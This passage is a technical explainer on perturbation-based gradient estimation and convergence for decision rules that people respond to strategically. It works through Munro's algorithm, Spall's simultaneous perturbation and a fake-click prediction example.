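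With K coefficients, the classical method moves them one at a time and so needs 2K measurements for every step. Chen, Duncan and Pasik-Duncan (1999), in *A Kiefer–Wolfowitz Algorithm with Randomized Differences*, trace the way round this to J. Koronacki, who in 1975 moved all the variables together in a random direction. James Spall reintroduced the idea in 1992 as simultaneous perturbation. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, estimates the slope of a loss in coefficient j as

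[L̂(β + hε) − L̂(β − hε)] / (2hεⱼ)

The numerator is the same for every coefficient, so two measurements are enough to estimate the gradient, however many coefficients there are. Spall found that, in the long run, one random change to all the variables is usually as useful for optimisation as a full set of separate changes. In a simulation of a wastewater plant controlled by a neural network with 412 weights, simultaneous perturbation and the classical method, which changes each weight separately, reached similar accuracy after 80 steps, but simultaneous perturbation used 160 measurements instead of 65,920.

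Munro's algorithm is similarly efficient within a batch because it uses every agent's result to estimate every slope. If the planner instead split the batch into K groups and perturbed one coefficient in each, each slope estimate would use only n/K agents, and its standard error would be about √K times as large.

### One-point and two-point estimators

These are all zeroth-order methods, meaning that they use only noisy values of the objective and never its derivatives. Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, set out the main versions in a common form. Let v be a direction in which the planner moves the coefficients, and κ a scaling factor. The two basic estimators are

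- one-point: (κ/h) Π̂(β + hv) v
- two-point: (κ/2h) [Π̂(β + hv) − Π̂(β − hv)] v

The planner can also average either of them over several directions. As derived above, κvv′ must average to I. With random signs, or with directions whose components are independent standard normal variables, κ is 1. A direction drawn uniformly from the unit sphere has length 1, so vv′ averages to I/K and κ must be K. The classical method corresponds to averaging over the K coordinate directions, again with κ = K.

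The two-point estimator is the same as Spall's when the perturbations are random signs, since dividing by 1 or −1 is the same as multiplying by it. Spall rules out normal perturbations because his formula divides by them, and a perturbation close to zero would make the estimate enormous. The two-point formula multiplies by the perturbation, so it doesn't have this problem.

The distribution of the random directions slightly affects the bias. For normal directions, Tang, Ren and Li (2020), in *Zeroth-Order Feedback Optimization for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, use a result of Nesterov and Spokoiny. On average, the two-point estimate is exactly the gradient of a smoothed objective, which is Π averaged over rules drawn from a normal distribution centred on β. The bias is the difference between this gradient and the true one, and the planner can reduce it by narrowing the distribution. In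 the click example with h = 0.1, normal directions would give an average slope of 3.09 for β1, compared with 3.03 for random signs, because a normal variable is occasionally large and the loss curves more steeply further out.

Researchers disagree about which directions are best. Spall cites a result that random signs are optimal for his estimator in the long run. Hikima and Takeda find that averaging over several sphere or normal directions gives a better guarantee than coordinate directions or random signs. In their sharper bounds, the number of observations needed grows with K² for sphere or normal directions and with K^2.5 for the other two. These are upper limits on what each method needs, so they don't prove that random signs do worse in practice. The difference hardly matters for a rule with two coefficients.

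The choice between one point and two matters much more. Suppose that the platform gives the same rule to everyone in a batch, and that batches are so large that sampling error disappears. With h = 0.1, these are the slopes it might estimate for β1 at the naive rule, where the true value is 3.0:

| Estimator | Batches needed | Possible estimates for β1 |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient at a time | 4 | 3.03 |
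| Two-point, random signs | 2 | 1.52 or 4.55 |
| One-point, random signs | 1 | −16.3, −13.9, 19.4 or 23.0 |

Each row averages 3.03 when the estimates are equally likely. The two-point estimates are off by about 1.5 because β0 moves at the same time, and a single pair of batches cannot separate the two effects. The one-point estimates are off by 16 to 20. If the platform observes a loss of 2.3 at the rule (0.1, 1.1), it has no second loss to compare it with, so the formula divides the whole 2.3 by 0.1 and gives 23. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that a one-point estimate scales with the function value rather than the gradient. Halving h would roughly double these errors, and a larger batch would not reduce them.

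Munro's regression without an intercept has a milder form of the same weakness, because (1/nh) Σεᵢπᵢ is an average of n one-point estimates, one per agent. Much of the error cancels when about half the agents draw each sign, and an intercept removes the rest by comparing each result with the batch average.

A planner would use the one-point form only if it could not obtain a second measurement under the same conditions. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, study such a case, where the cost function changes every round and the planner learns only the cost of the point it chose. They show that one evaluation at a random point is enough to approximate gradient descent, although the regret bound is weaker than with full information. Spall finds that two measurements are usually more efficient overall, but recommends considering a single one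 when the system changes too fast for successive measurements to be comparable.

Even two measurements are noisier here than in most optimisation problems. If the data do not depend on the rule, a planner can evaluate β + hv and β − hv on the same data point. Most of the noise then cancels, and a smaller h gives a better estimate. Hikima and Takeda stress that this is impossible when the data respond to the rule, because the planner has to deploy each rule to see its data, and each deployment gives different random draws. The difference between the two measurements therefore stays noisy as h shrinks, and dividing by a smaller h magnifies that noise.

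In the click example, if the platform could observe the same 500 posts under both weights, with the same producers and quality, the standard error for β1 would be about 0.23 and would stay near that level for smaller h. With 1,000 different posts, the standard error is 0.77 and nearly doubles when h is halved.

### One perturbation per agent or one per batch

In Munro's algorithm, agents in the same batch face different rules. The planner could instead give everyone in a batch the same perturbed rule and compare batches, as in the table above. Wager and Xu call these approaches local and global experimentation. They find that local experimentation estimates the gradient far more efficiently in their marketplace, where the global version offers every supplier the same payment on a given day. A batch of a thousand agents provides a thousand comparisons if each agent has its own signs, but only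 one if they all share the same signs. With individual signs, all the combinations also occur within one batch, so the regression can separate the effects of the different coefficients.

Perturbing each producer separately also keeps events that affect a whole day from distorting the estimate. Suppose the platform tests β + hε on Monday and β − hε on Tuesday, and a news story makes quality harder to predict on Tuesday, raising every squared error by 0.2. The two-point estimate then shifts by 0.2/(2h), or 1.0, in a direction that depends on which signs the platform drew. If each day's producers had their own signs, the story would raise the losses of producers with plus and minus signs equally, and the intercept would absorb the increase. But this works only for events that don't change the slope. If fake clicks became cheaper on Tuesday, producers would respond more strongly, and the platform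 would correctly estimate Tuesday's slope, which may differ from Wednesday's.

The main drawback of separate perturbations is that each agent has to notice and respond to a personal rule. Munro made this possible in a small trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short tasks for pay. Respondents first reported their income and age without knowing about any bonus. On the next page, they answered questions about education and car ownership, and were offered a bonus that rose with the income the rule predicted for them. The page updated the displayed bonus as they changed their answers, so they could see what each answer was worth without having to understand a formula. For 400 respondents, Munro varied the coefficients slightly from person to person.

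Many planners could not do this so easily. A producer may be unable to tell a weight of 0.9 from one of 1.1 after only a few posts. If only half the producers noticed their own weight and the rest responded to a weight of 1, the fitted slope would average about 2.27 instead of 3.03. That estimate would be accurate for the conditions of the experiment, but it would understate the effect of a permanent change that everyone eventually noticed. Also, a producer who learns that others have a different weight may respond to the average weight, or to a guess about what the platform will do next.

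Sometimes the same rule has to apply to everyone. Spall describes a method for timing traffic signals in which engineers make small changes to every signal in a network at once and measure the resulting flow. They cannot give each driver different lights, so each measurement takes time. According to Spall, changing all the signals together cuts the time needed to find a good strategy from years or decades to several months. A college that must publish a single admissions formula has a similar constraint, but may get only one measurement a year.

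A planner can also choose something in between, such as one perturbation for each town or country. People under different rules are then less likely to meet, but the number of regions limits the experiment's precision. Wager and Xu give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries, whose effective sample size is at most 100 if it randomises by country.

Perturbing the rule separately for each agent also requires that an agent's result not depend on the rules other agents face. In the click example, one producer's fake clicks do not affect another's prediction, so this condition holds. When agents compete for a limited number of places or customers, their results depend on each other's rules, and the regression misses part of the effect of changing the rule for everyone.

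## When does the estimate converge to the true gradient?

The gradient estimate from one batch has a bias of order h² and a sampling error that grows as h shrinks. For both to vanish, the planner has to shrink h as batches grow, but slowly enough that the sampling error still goes to zero.

### Munro's convergence theorem

Munro's Theorem 1 makes this precise for a single round, with β fixed. Suppose that the planner sets

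h = cn^(−α)

where c is a positive constant and α lies strictly between 0 and ½. Then the fitted slopes Γ converge in probability to ∇Π(β) as n grows. In other words, for any margin of error, however small, the chance that Γ misses the gradient by more than that margin goes to zero.

The proof below assumes that Π has three continuous derivatives near β and that the average of π² is at most some finite v for all rules near β. Let g = (1/nh) Σ εᵢπᵢ. Then Γ = (Q′Q/(nh²))⁻¹g.

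1. The matrix Q′Q/(nh²) is the batch average of εᵢεᵢ′. It does not depend on h, and by the law of large numbers it converges to I.
2. By the Taylor expansion, the mean of g differs from ∇Π(β) by at most Ch² for some constant C.
3. Each component of g is an average of n independent terms, and each term is a result multiplied by 1/h or −1/h. The variance of one term is at most v/h², so the variance of the average is at most v/(nh²).
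4. With h = cn^(−α), the bias is at most Cc²n^(−2α) and the variance at most (v/c²)n^(−(1−2α)). Both go to zero if α is between 0 and ½. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that g misses its mean by more than δ is at most its variance divided by δ², so g converges to the gradient. Multiplying g by a matrix that converges to I leaves the limit unchanged.

Munro's own proof first lets n grow with h fixed, so that the average results of the plus and minus groups converge to their true values, and then lets h go to zero. In the theorem, n and h change together, which this argument does not strictly cover. The variance bound in step 3 covers this case and shows why α must be below ½. At α = ½, nh² stays constant, so the sampling error does not shrink as n grows. If the platform in the click example started with h = 0.1 for 1,000 producers and reduced h at that rate, its standard error at the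 stable rule would stay near 0.5 however many producers it observed.

### Balancing bias against noise

The choice of α within the permitted range strongly affects how fast the estimate converges. The bias falls like n^(−2α) and the standard error like n^(−(½−α)), so the overall error falls at the slower of these two rates. It falls fastest when the rates are equal, at α = 1/6. The perturbation size is then of order n^(−1/6) and the error of order n^(−1/3). To halve the error, the planner needs eight times as many agents, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. With α = 0.4, which the theorem also allows, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many.

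These rates depend on how smooth the objective is. Hikima and Takeda also consider a weaker assumption, where the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two rules, but the second derivatives may change abruptly. The bias can then be of order h instead of h². *Enhanced Balancing of Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Stochastic Estimation* (2019) gives a general formula. If the bias is of order h^p and the variance is of order 1/(nh²), the mean squared error falls at best like n^(−p/(p+1)). With p = 1, the root-mean-square error falls like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many agents.

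The planner also has to choose c. If the bias is Bh² and the residual standard deviation is s, the mean squared error is roughly B²h⁴ + s²/(nh²). This is smallest at

h = (s²/(2nB²))^(1/6)

which is equivalent to the formula in Li, Lam and Peng (2026), in *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*. At the retraining fixed point of the click example, B is about 2.6 for the slope in β1, and s is about 1.6 for small h. The true slope there is about 0.25. The table shows the best h for different batch sizes. The overall error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance, and the last column shows how much the experiment raises the average loss while it runs.

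| Batch size | Best h | Bias | Standard error | Overall error | Extra loss per producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

With 1,000 producers and h = 0.1, the standard error of 0.52 is twice the slope, so the estimate would have the wrong sign in about three in ten batches. Raising h to 0.24 reduces the overall error to 0.30, which is still larger than the slope, and makes the experiment more than five times as costly per producer. At h = 0.1, the platform needs about 17,500 producers before the slope is twice its standard error. At the naive rule, where the slope is 3.0, about 260 producers are enough.

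Experimenting on those 17,500 producers would add about 800 to the platform's total squared error. The best rule saves only about 0.009 per producer compared with the stable rule, so even if the experiment led straight to the best rule, the platform would need roughly 90,000 more producers to offset the added error. Changing h would make little difference, because the total added error is proportional to nh² and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to nh². Reaching a given level of precision therefore adds about the same error whether the platform makes large changes for a few producers or small changes for many.

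The planner does not know B or s in advance. Li and colleagues recommend a pilot that estimates the slope at two perturbation sizes. Because the bias grows with h², the planner can estimate B from the difference between the two estimates, and s from the spread of the results. They prove that even if the pilot uses a negligible share of the observations, the final error is, to first order, the same as if the planner had known the best h from the start. But they designed the method for computer simulations, where trying a large perturbation takes only computing time. A lender would have to try the larger perturbations on real borrowers.

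Their formula also assumes that B is not zero. In the coupon example B is zero, so a larger h always gives a more precise estimate.

### When responses jump

The theorem allows individual responses to jump, as in the coupon example, provided people differ enough for the average result to be smooth.

Suppose that leaving the product in the cart costs every customer who would buy anyway $4.50, instead of anything from $0 to $10. A coupon is worth $5, so they all start imitating the reluctant customers as soon as q exceeds 0.9. Average profit rises with q until it reaches $6.69 at that point, and then drops at once to $4.44. There is no gradient at 0.9. If the seller perturbs q around this value, the customers with a plus imitate and those with a minus don't. The gap in profit hardly shrinks as h does, so dividing it by 2h gives larger and larger estimates:

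| Customers who would buy anyway | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have the same cost | −10.6 | −21.9 | −111.9 |
| Costs range from $0 to $10 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Same cost, but each misjudges q | −7.1 | −8.0 | −8.3 |

In the last row, each customer perceives q with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. Customers then start to imitate at different values of q, although their costs are identical, and average profit has a slope of −8.35 at 0.9. Variation in either costs or perception is therefore enough to restore the gradient here.

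Without such variation, the method can also mislead the seller away from the jump. At q = 0.8 and h = 0.05, it correctly estimates a slope of 1.875, so the seller would raise q. The estimate does not reveal the drop at higher q.

When a rule accepts or rejects people, the full gradient or its direct part may also fail to exist. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches a cutoff, and all applicants start at 600 and would make the effort to gain up to 20 points for a loan. The approval rate drops from 100 per cent to zero as the cutoff passes 620, so it has no gradient there. Now suppose instead that applicants' maximum gains are spread evenly between 10 and 30 points. Half of them reach a cutoff of 620 and 45 per cent reach a cutoff of 621, so the approval rate changes smoothly and the full gradient exists. The direct part doesn't, because applicants gain nothing from going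 past the cutoff and every approved applicant therefore scores exactly 620. If their scores stayed fixed, raising the cutoff to 621 would reject them all. The perturbation method can still work because it estimates the full gradient without separating out the direct part.

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that varied costs do not remove this bunching, because costs affect who moves but not where they move to. The bunching is a serious problem for retraining, which relies on the direct part. They prove that in a model with one characteristic and a hard cutoff, no stable rule exists and retraining oscillates if some people respond in this way and others never do.

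Real data often look smoother than this. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite FICO credit scores from 2003, whose distribution appears continuous even though lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans. The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives owners a reason to buy just enough fake reviews to reach the next rounding point. But another study found no significant jump at those points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did bunch at the cutoffs while teachers could adjust their pupils' marks, and the bunching disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. Exact bunching may therefore require people to know the rule and control their characteristics precisely, as the teachers could.

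To account for smoother data, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each person best responds to β + ξ instead of β, where ξ is a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Some people therefore overshoot the cutoff and others fall short. If people's original characteristics also vary continuously, the distribution of the characteristics they show changes smoothly with the rule. Between two rules a distance r apart, the share of people in any given range of characteristics differs by at most r/(2σ). This bound weakens as σ shrinks, and the jump returns at σ = 0, so the planner should keep h well below σ. In the table, h = 0.1 is as large as the standard deviation of customers' errors, and the estimate is −7.1 instead of −8.35.

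People may also know the rule exactly but have imperfect control over their characteristics. In Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, students decide how much to prepare for an exam but cannot determine their exact score. An extra point of preparation then raises a student's chance of admission gradually. If admission is worth 1 and the second derivative of the cost of preparation is at least k, the student's best choice changes smoothly with the rule when the variance of the noise exceeds

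1/(k√(2πe))

Under this condition, the cost always curves upwards more than the chance of admission does, so the student's payoff has a single peak. For a student whose cost is one tenth of the squared improvement in points, k is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the noise must be above about 1.1 points. With less noise, the student may switch abruptly from working hard to giving up as the cutoff rises.

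### Whether people respond to their own rule

The proof also assumes that each agent responds to the perturbed rule β + hε. Let F(b, r) be the average result when the planner applies rule b to agents who respond to rule r. The objective is Π(β) = F(β, β), so its gradient is F₁ + F₂, where F₁ (the direct part) is the gradient in b with r held fixed, and F₂ (the response part) is the gradient in r with b held fixed.

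Suppose that agents know only the published average rule β and respond to that. The average result for agents with signs ε is then

F(β + hε, β) = F(β, β) + hε′F₁ + terms of order h²

Multiplying by ε/h and averaging over the signs leaves F₁, with an error that goes to zero as h does, so the regression recovers only the direct part. If a share p of agents respond to their own rule and the rest respond to the published one, the regression recovers F₁ + pF₂.

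At the retraining fixed point, F₁ is zero. If no producer noticed their own weight, the estimated slope would converge to zero there, and the platform would conclude that the stable rule was the best one. A planner who followed such estimates would run a costly experiment and still look for the same rule as a planner who retrained. If half the producers noticed, the slope would appear to be about 0.125 instead of 0.25, and the platform would need about 70,000 producers instead of 17,500 to detect it.

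A larger batch does not correct this error, and shrinking h as the theorem requires may make it worse. Suppose producers ignore any difference of up to 0.05 from the published weight. Once h falls below 0.05, nobody responds to their own perturbation and the estimate converges to the direct part. The platform would do better to keep h at 0.1 and accept a bias of 0.026.

Random errors in judging the weights do not cause the same problem. Producers who make them still respond more, on average, to a weight of 0.975 than to one of 0.775. They would also misjudge the final rule in the same way, so the objective already includes their mistakes. The estimate is wrong when people's beliefs do not track their own rule, or when the experiment changes how well they understand that rule. For example, a gradient from Munro's Mechanical Turk survey applies to a planner who will keep showing people their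 bonus as they answer. It may overstate the response if people later have to work out the rewards themselves.

A field experiment in Kenya offers some evidence on how well people respond to a stated rule. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) studied 1,557 people using an app that recorded how they used their phones. For example, the app paid some participants if it guessed from this behaviour that they had a high income. According to Jagadeesan and colleagues, participants who could see the rule's coefficients tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though their responses varied widely. Participants who could not see the coefficients often moved in the wrong direction. Disclosing the rule also reduced the performance of standard prediction methods by an average of 23 per cent, so people evidently used the information.

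This supports announcing the coefficients, as Munro's algorithm does. It is weaker evidence that people would respond to a small change in them, because publishing a secret rule is a much larger change than most perturbations.

People's mistakes may also be systematic. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misperceive the weights and so put too much effort into some characteristics and too little into others. Its user studies support the existence of such biases. The perturbation method can allow for such a bias without identifying it, provided the bias stays the same after the experiment.

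### Agents who compare or choose their rules

The variance calculation treats agents' results as independent, and the F₁ + F₂ formula requires each agent's behaviour to depend only on their own rule. Both assumptions may fail if agents talk to each other. Suppose producers compare weights in groups of m and each responds to the group's average. One producer's perturbation then moves that average by only 1/m of its size, so the regression recovers F₁ + F₂/m. It misses half of F₂ with groups of two and nine tenths with groups of ten.

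The planner can correct this by giving everyone in a group the same signs, if it knows who belongs to which group. This makes the estimate slightly less precise if the members' results are otherwise unrelated, but much less precise if the members tend to do well or badly together.

Customers may also try to choose their rule. A customer who learns that some accounts have a better chance of a coupon might open several and keep the best. The customers under each rule would no longer be a random sample. To prevent this, the seller has to tie the rule to the person instead of the account. The seller also has to include customers who leave after seeing their rule in the estimate, since a rule that drives customers away would otherwise look better than it is.

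When places are limited, as in Sahoo and Wager's model of college admissions, one applicant's effort also affects another's chances. They extend the method to perturb the admission threshold as well, and prove that the estimate then converges to the full gradient, including the effect of this competition. They show that some shrinking sequence of perturbation sizes works, but give no range like Munro's.

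### Treating similar people differently

Even if every assumption holds, people may object that the experiment applies different rules to similar people. In the click example, two equally good posts, both with Z = 1 and with producers whose γ is 0.75, can get quite different predictions. With h = 0.1 around the stable rule, the prediction is 1.21 for the post with both coefficients raised and 0.55 for the post with both lowered. The gap is nearly half a standard deviation of quality and could noticeably affect the posts' placement.

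One reply is that chance determines who faces which rule, so the experiment does not favour any group in advance. Another is that any planner who updates a rule, including by retraining, treats similar people differently depending on when they arrive. These arguments are fairly convincing for post placement or coupons, but weaker for a loan or a college place, where a single decision can matter for years and the applicant may have no alternative. The law may also require a lender or a public college to apply one rule to everyone.

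The planner can make the differences smaller by reducing h, but then needs more people for the same precision. Halving h roughly halves each person's disadvantage but quadruples the number of people needed, so the total disadvantage doubles. The planner could instead compensate people who drew a less favourable rule, but the payment would have to be a fixed amount that did not depend on their characteristics. If the platform promised to restore whatever placement a post would have earned under the normal rule, producers would respond to the normal rule and the experiment would fail.

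Using one rule for everyone does not guarantee equal treatment either. Under the stable rule, a producer with a γ of 1.5 gets a prediction 1.15 higher than an equally good producer who cannot buy clicks. This gap is larger than the one between the two posts above, and it lasts as long as the rule is used. Under the best rule, the gap would be 0.97.

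## When do repeated gradient steps reach the best rule?

Even an accurate gradient estimate applies only at the current rule, so the planner has to make a new one after every step. Munro proves that the steps converge to the best rule if the objective has a single peak and the batches are large enough. The proof has gaps, but they can be repaired. Determining in advance whether the objective has a single peak is harder.

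### Munro's theorem on repeated steps

Let β(t) be the rule in round t, β* the best rule, and ‖v‖ the length of a vector v. After round t, the planner moves the coefficients by 2η/(t + 1) times the estimated gradient. Munro's Theorem 2 makes three assumptions:

- The objective Π is strongly concave, curving downwards at least as fast as the quadratic −σ‖β‖²/2 for some σ > 0.
- The length of the gradient never exceeds some number M.
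- The step size η is greater than 1/σ.

Then, for any fixed number of rounds T, the probability that

(1/T) Σ t[Π(β*) − Π(β(t))] ≤ ηM²/2

goes to one as the batch size n goes to infinity. The sum runs from t = 1 to T.

The term in square brackets is the regret in round t, the result lost by not using the best rule. Multiplying it by t gives later rounds more weight. If regret falls in proportion to 1/t, t times the regret stays roughly constant, so a bound that does not grow with T corresponds to a 1/t decline. The unweighted sum of regrets may keep growing, but no faster than the logarithm of T, as Wager and Xu note for a similar theorem.

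Munro also shows (Corollary 1) that the final rule approaches the best one. The squared distance between them, ‖β* − β(T)‖², is at most 2ηM²/(σT) with probability going to one as n grows.

### How the proof works

Munro adapts a proof by Wager and Xu that treats the updates as a form of mirror descent. In this family of methods, the next point is a compromise between following the gradients so far and staying close to earlier points. Here, β(t + 1) is the β that maximises

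Σ s β′Γ(s) − (1/2η) Σ s‖β − β(s)‖²

where Γ(s) is the gradient estimate from round s and both sums run from s = 1 to t. Setting the derivative to zero gives the planner's update, β(t + 1) = β(t) + 2ηΓ(t)/(t + 1). The rest of the proof has four steps:

1. A general inequality from Orabona, Crammer and Cesa-Bianchi (2013), in *A Generalized Online Mirror Descent with Applications to Classification and Regression*, limits how much better any fixed rule β could have done against the estimated gradients. In this case it gives Σ t(β − β(t))′Γ(t) ≤ (1/2η) Σ t‖β − β(t)‖² + η Σ [t/(t + 1)]‖Γ(t)‖².
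2. As n grows, each Γ(t) converges to the true gradient, so the planner can replace one with the other. This requires the single-batch error bounds to hold at every rule the planner might reach.
3. Because the gradient is no longer than M, the last term is at most ηTM².
4. Strong concavity means that Π(β) − Π(β(t)) is at most (β − β(t))′∇Π(β(t)) − (σ/2)‖β − β(t)‖². After multiplying by t and summing, the squared distances here cancel those in step 1, because σ is greater than 1/η.

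This leaves a time-weighted average regret of at most ηM², twice the bound that Munro states. The difference comes from step 1, where Munro has η/2 instead of ηt/(t + 1), which is correct in the first round but too small in later ones. Munro also has a plus sign before the squared distance in step 4, which should be a minus sign. Neither error affects the rate of convergence.

### Why the coefficients need limits

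Munro states the theorem for coefficients of any size, but without a limit on their size, its first two assumptions contradict each other. Under strong concavity, the length of the gradient at any rule is at least σ times the rule's distance from the peak, so the gradient exceeds any bound M far enough from the peak.

The planner can avoid this by choosing a bounded, convex set of rules that contains the best one. Whenever a step leaves the set, the planner moves to the nearest rule inside it. This move never increases the distance to the best rule, so the proof still holds. Wager and Xu restrict their payment to an interval in this way, and *Zeroth-Order Methods for Convex-Concave Minmax Problems* (Maheshwari, Chiu and colleagues, 2021) restricts all its variables to bounded sets from the start.

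The click example shows that this is more than a technicality. Multiplying out its loss gives

L(β) = 1 + (1 − β1)² + 0.75β1⁴ + β0² + 1.5β0β1²

The second derivative is 2 in β0 and 2 + 9β1² + 3β0 in β1, and the mixed derivative is 3β1. The determinant of this matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is therefore

2(2 + 9β1² + 3β0) − 9β1² = 4 + 9β1² + 6β0

The loss is convex wherever the determinant of its Hessian is positive. At the best rule the determinant is about 6.9, and the curvature ranges from 0.93 to 7.44 depending on the direction. At β0 = −1 and β1 = 0 the determinant is −2, so the loss is convex near the best rule but not everywhere.

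Suppose the platform keeps β0 between −0.6 and 0, and β1 between 0.5 and 1. This region contains the naive rule, the stable rule and the best rule. Within it, the loss is strongly convex with σ ≈ 0.71, and the gradient is never longer than M ≈ 3.35. The theorem then requires η to be above 1.41.

With η = 1.42 and no limits on the coefficients, β1 would diverge even if the platform knew every gradient exactly. Starting from the naive weight of 1, the first step would take β1 to −3.3, the second to about 83, and the third to about −1.2 million. The loss contains a fourth power, so its gradient grows much faster than the step sizes shrink. With the limits, the rule swings between opposite sides of the permitted set for several rounds and then settles. After 15 rounds, its loss is 1.117, which matches the best rule's loss to three decimals.

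### Whether the last rule converges

Corollary 1 concerns the final rule, but Theorem 2 only bounds an average over all rounds. To derive the corollary from the theorem, Munro assumes that the final rule is at least as close to the best one as the earlier rules are on average. This need not be true. In the click run with limits, the third rule is back at the naive starting point, farther from the best rule than the second was.

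A planner who uses an average of the rules doesn't need this assumption. Give the rule from round t a weight proportional to t:

β̄ = [2/(T(T + 1))] Σ tβ(t)

Jensen's inequality bounds the squared distance from this average, β̄, to β* by the weighted average of the individual squared distances. Munro's argument then proves essentially the same bound for β̄ that the corollary claims for the last rule. Wager and Xu state their own result for this weighted average of the rules.

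The last rule also converges, although proving it takes a different argument. Let d(t) be the distance from β(t) to β*. With exact gradients, expanding the square after one step gives

d(t + 1)² ≤ d(t)² − [4η/(t + 1)](β* − β(t))′∇Π(β(t)) + 4η²M²/(t + 1)²

Strong concavity makes the product of β* − β(t) and the gradient at least σd(t)². If η is at least 1/(2σ), multiplying through by t(t + 1) gives

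t(t + 1)d(t + 1)² ≤ (t − 1)t d(t)² + 4η²M²

The left side in one round is the first term on the right in the next. Adding up the rounds therefore leaves

d(T + 1)² ≤ 4η²M²/(T + 1)

The last rule approaches the best one at the rate Munro claims, but with a constant more than twice as large. The bound is also very loose. For the click example with η = 1.42, it is about 91/(T + 1), while the squared distance between any two permitted rules is at most 0.61. The bound is therefore uninformative for about the first 150 rounds, although the platform is close to the best rule after 15.

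### How the step size affects progress

The planner has to choose η without knowing σ, and a bad choice can add more to the loss than using a stable rule instead of the best one. The table gives the loss in the click example when the platform starts from the naive rule and knows each gradient exactly.

| Step size | After 3 rounds | After 15 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.05 | 1.229 | 1.168 | 1.136 |
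| η = 1.42, with limits | 1.432 | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| η = 1.42, with limits, counting from t = 20 | 1.150 | 1.120 | 1.117 |

With η = 0.05, the platform makes good progress at first and then almost stops. After 1,000 rounds, its loss is still above the 1.125 it could get from retraining. The steps become too small before the rule gets close to the best value along the flattest direction, where the curvature σ is only 0.93. If η is below 1/(2σ), the remaining distance in that direction falls roughly like T^(−2ησ), which here is T^(−0.09).

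A large η avoids this but makes the first steps too long. One remedy, shown in the last row, is to start counting rounds at t = 20, so the first step multiplies the gradient by 0.135 instead of 1.42. The argument for the last rule still applies, with an extra term that accounts for the starting distance and shrinks like 1/T².

### What happens with small batches

Munro's theorem fixes the number of rounds, T, and then lets the batch size, n, go to infinity. In that limit there is no sampling error, so the planner follows exact gradients. The theorem does not specify how large n must be for a given T, and the necessary size could grow with T. A platform with 1,000 producers per batch therefore cannot use the 1/T rate to work out how close it will be to the best rule after 100 batches.

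With exact gradients, a fixed step size can converge faster than shrinking steps. Near the best click rule, a platform that always multiplied the gradient by 0.24 would remove at least 21 per cent of the remaining distance in every round. Smaller steps help when the estimates are noisy, because they average the noise over many batches. Munro's theorem does not cover noisy estimates.

The argument for the last rule can include noise. Suppose that each gradient estimate is right on average, and that the sampling variances of its components add up to at most V. The noise then cancels on average in the middle term of the expansion and adds V to the squared length of the gradient. The expected squared distance after T rounds is at most

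4η²(M² + V)/(T + 1)

For the click platform with 1,000 producers and h = 0.1, V is at most about 1.2, compared with an M² of 11.25, so sampling error raises the bound by only about a tenth. With much smaller batches, V is much larger than M². Since V is inversely proportional to n, the bound then depends mainly on nT, the total number of agents. Ten times as many batches of a tenth the size would give about the same bound, provided the planner can update that often.

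More rounds do not remove the bias. If h stays fixed, the rule settles where the average gradient estimate is zero, and its distance from the best rule is at most the size of the bias divided by σ. In the click example with h = 0.1, the rule would settle at β1 ≈ 0.803 and β0 ≈ −0.491. The loss there is less than 0.0001 above the minimum, but continuing to perturb the coefficients would add about 0.04 to the loss per post, so the platform should stop perturbing them, or reduce h, once the rule is close to the best one.

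### When agents' costs make the loss convex

All these results depend on the shape of the objective after people respond. Dong and colleagues find conditions on people's costs that make the planner's loss convex, in a model where only people whose true class is bad manipulate. In spam filtering, for example, spammers disguise their messages and honest senders do not.

In their model, an agent with natural characteristics x chooses a change w to maximise the gain in score β′w minus a cost f(w). The cost has to meet three conditions:

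- Every change costs something.
- The cost function is convex.
- Multiplying a change by a positive number a multiplies its cost by a^r, for some r above 1.

Under the third condition, doubling the size of a change more than doubles its cost. If the cost were proportional to the size of the change (r = 1), an agent would either do nothing or want to change without limit.

Let f*(β) be the largest net gain available to an agent who faces β. For any given change, the net gain β′w − f(w) is a straight-line function of β. The largest of many straight-line functions is convex, so f* is convex. The third condition also implies that, at the agent's best choice, the cost is exactly 1/r of the gain in score. The final score is therefore

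β′x + [r/(r − 1)]f*(β)

which is convex in β too. The planner uses logistic or hinge loss, the standard losses for logistic regression and support vector machines. For a spammer, both are increasing, convex functions of the score, and such a function of a convex score is itself convex. An honest sender's score is a straight-line function of β, so that loss is convex as well.

The cost of fake clicks, (X − Z)²/(2γ), meets all three conditions with r = 2. A producer's manipulation adds γβ1² to the prediction, and this term is convex in β1. But the platform uses squared error, which penalises predictions that are too low as well as too high. At β0 = −1 and β1 = 0, the platform underrates posts by 1 on average. If β1 moved away from zero in either direction, fake clicks would push predictions up towards the truth, so the loss curves downwards there.

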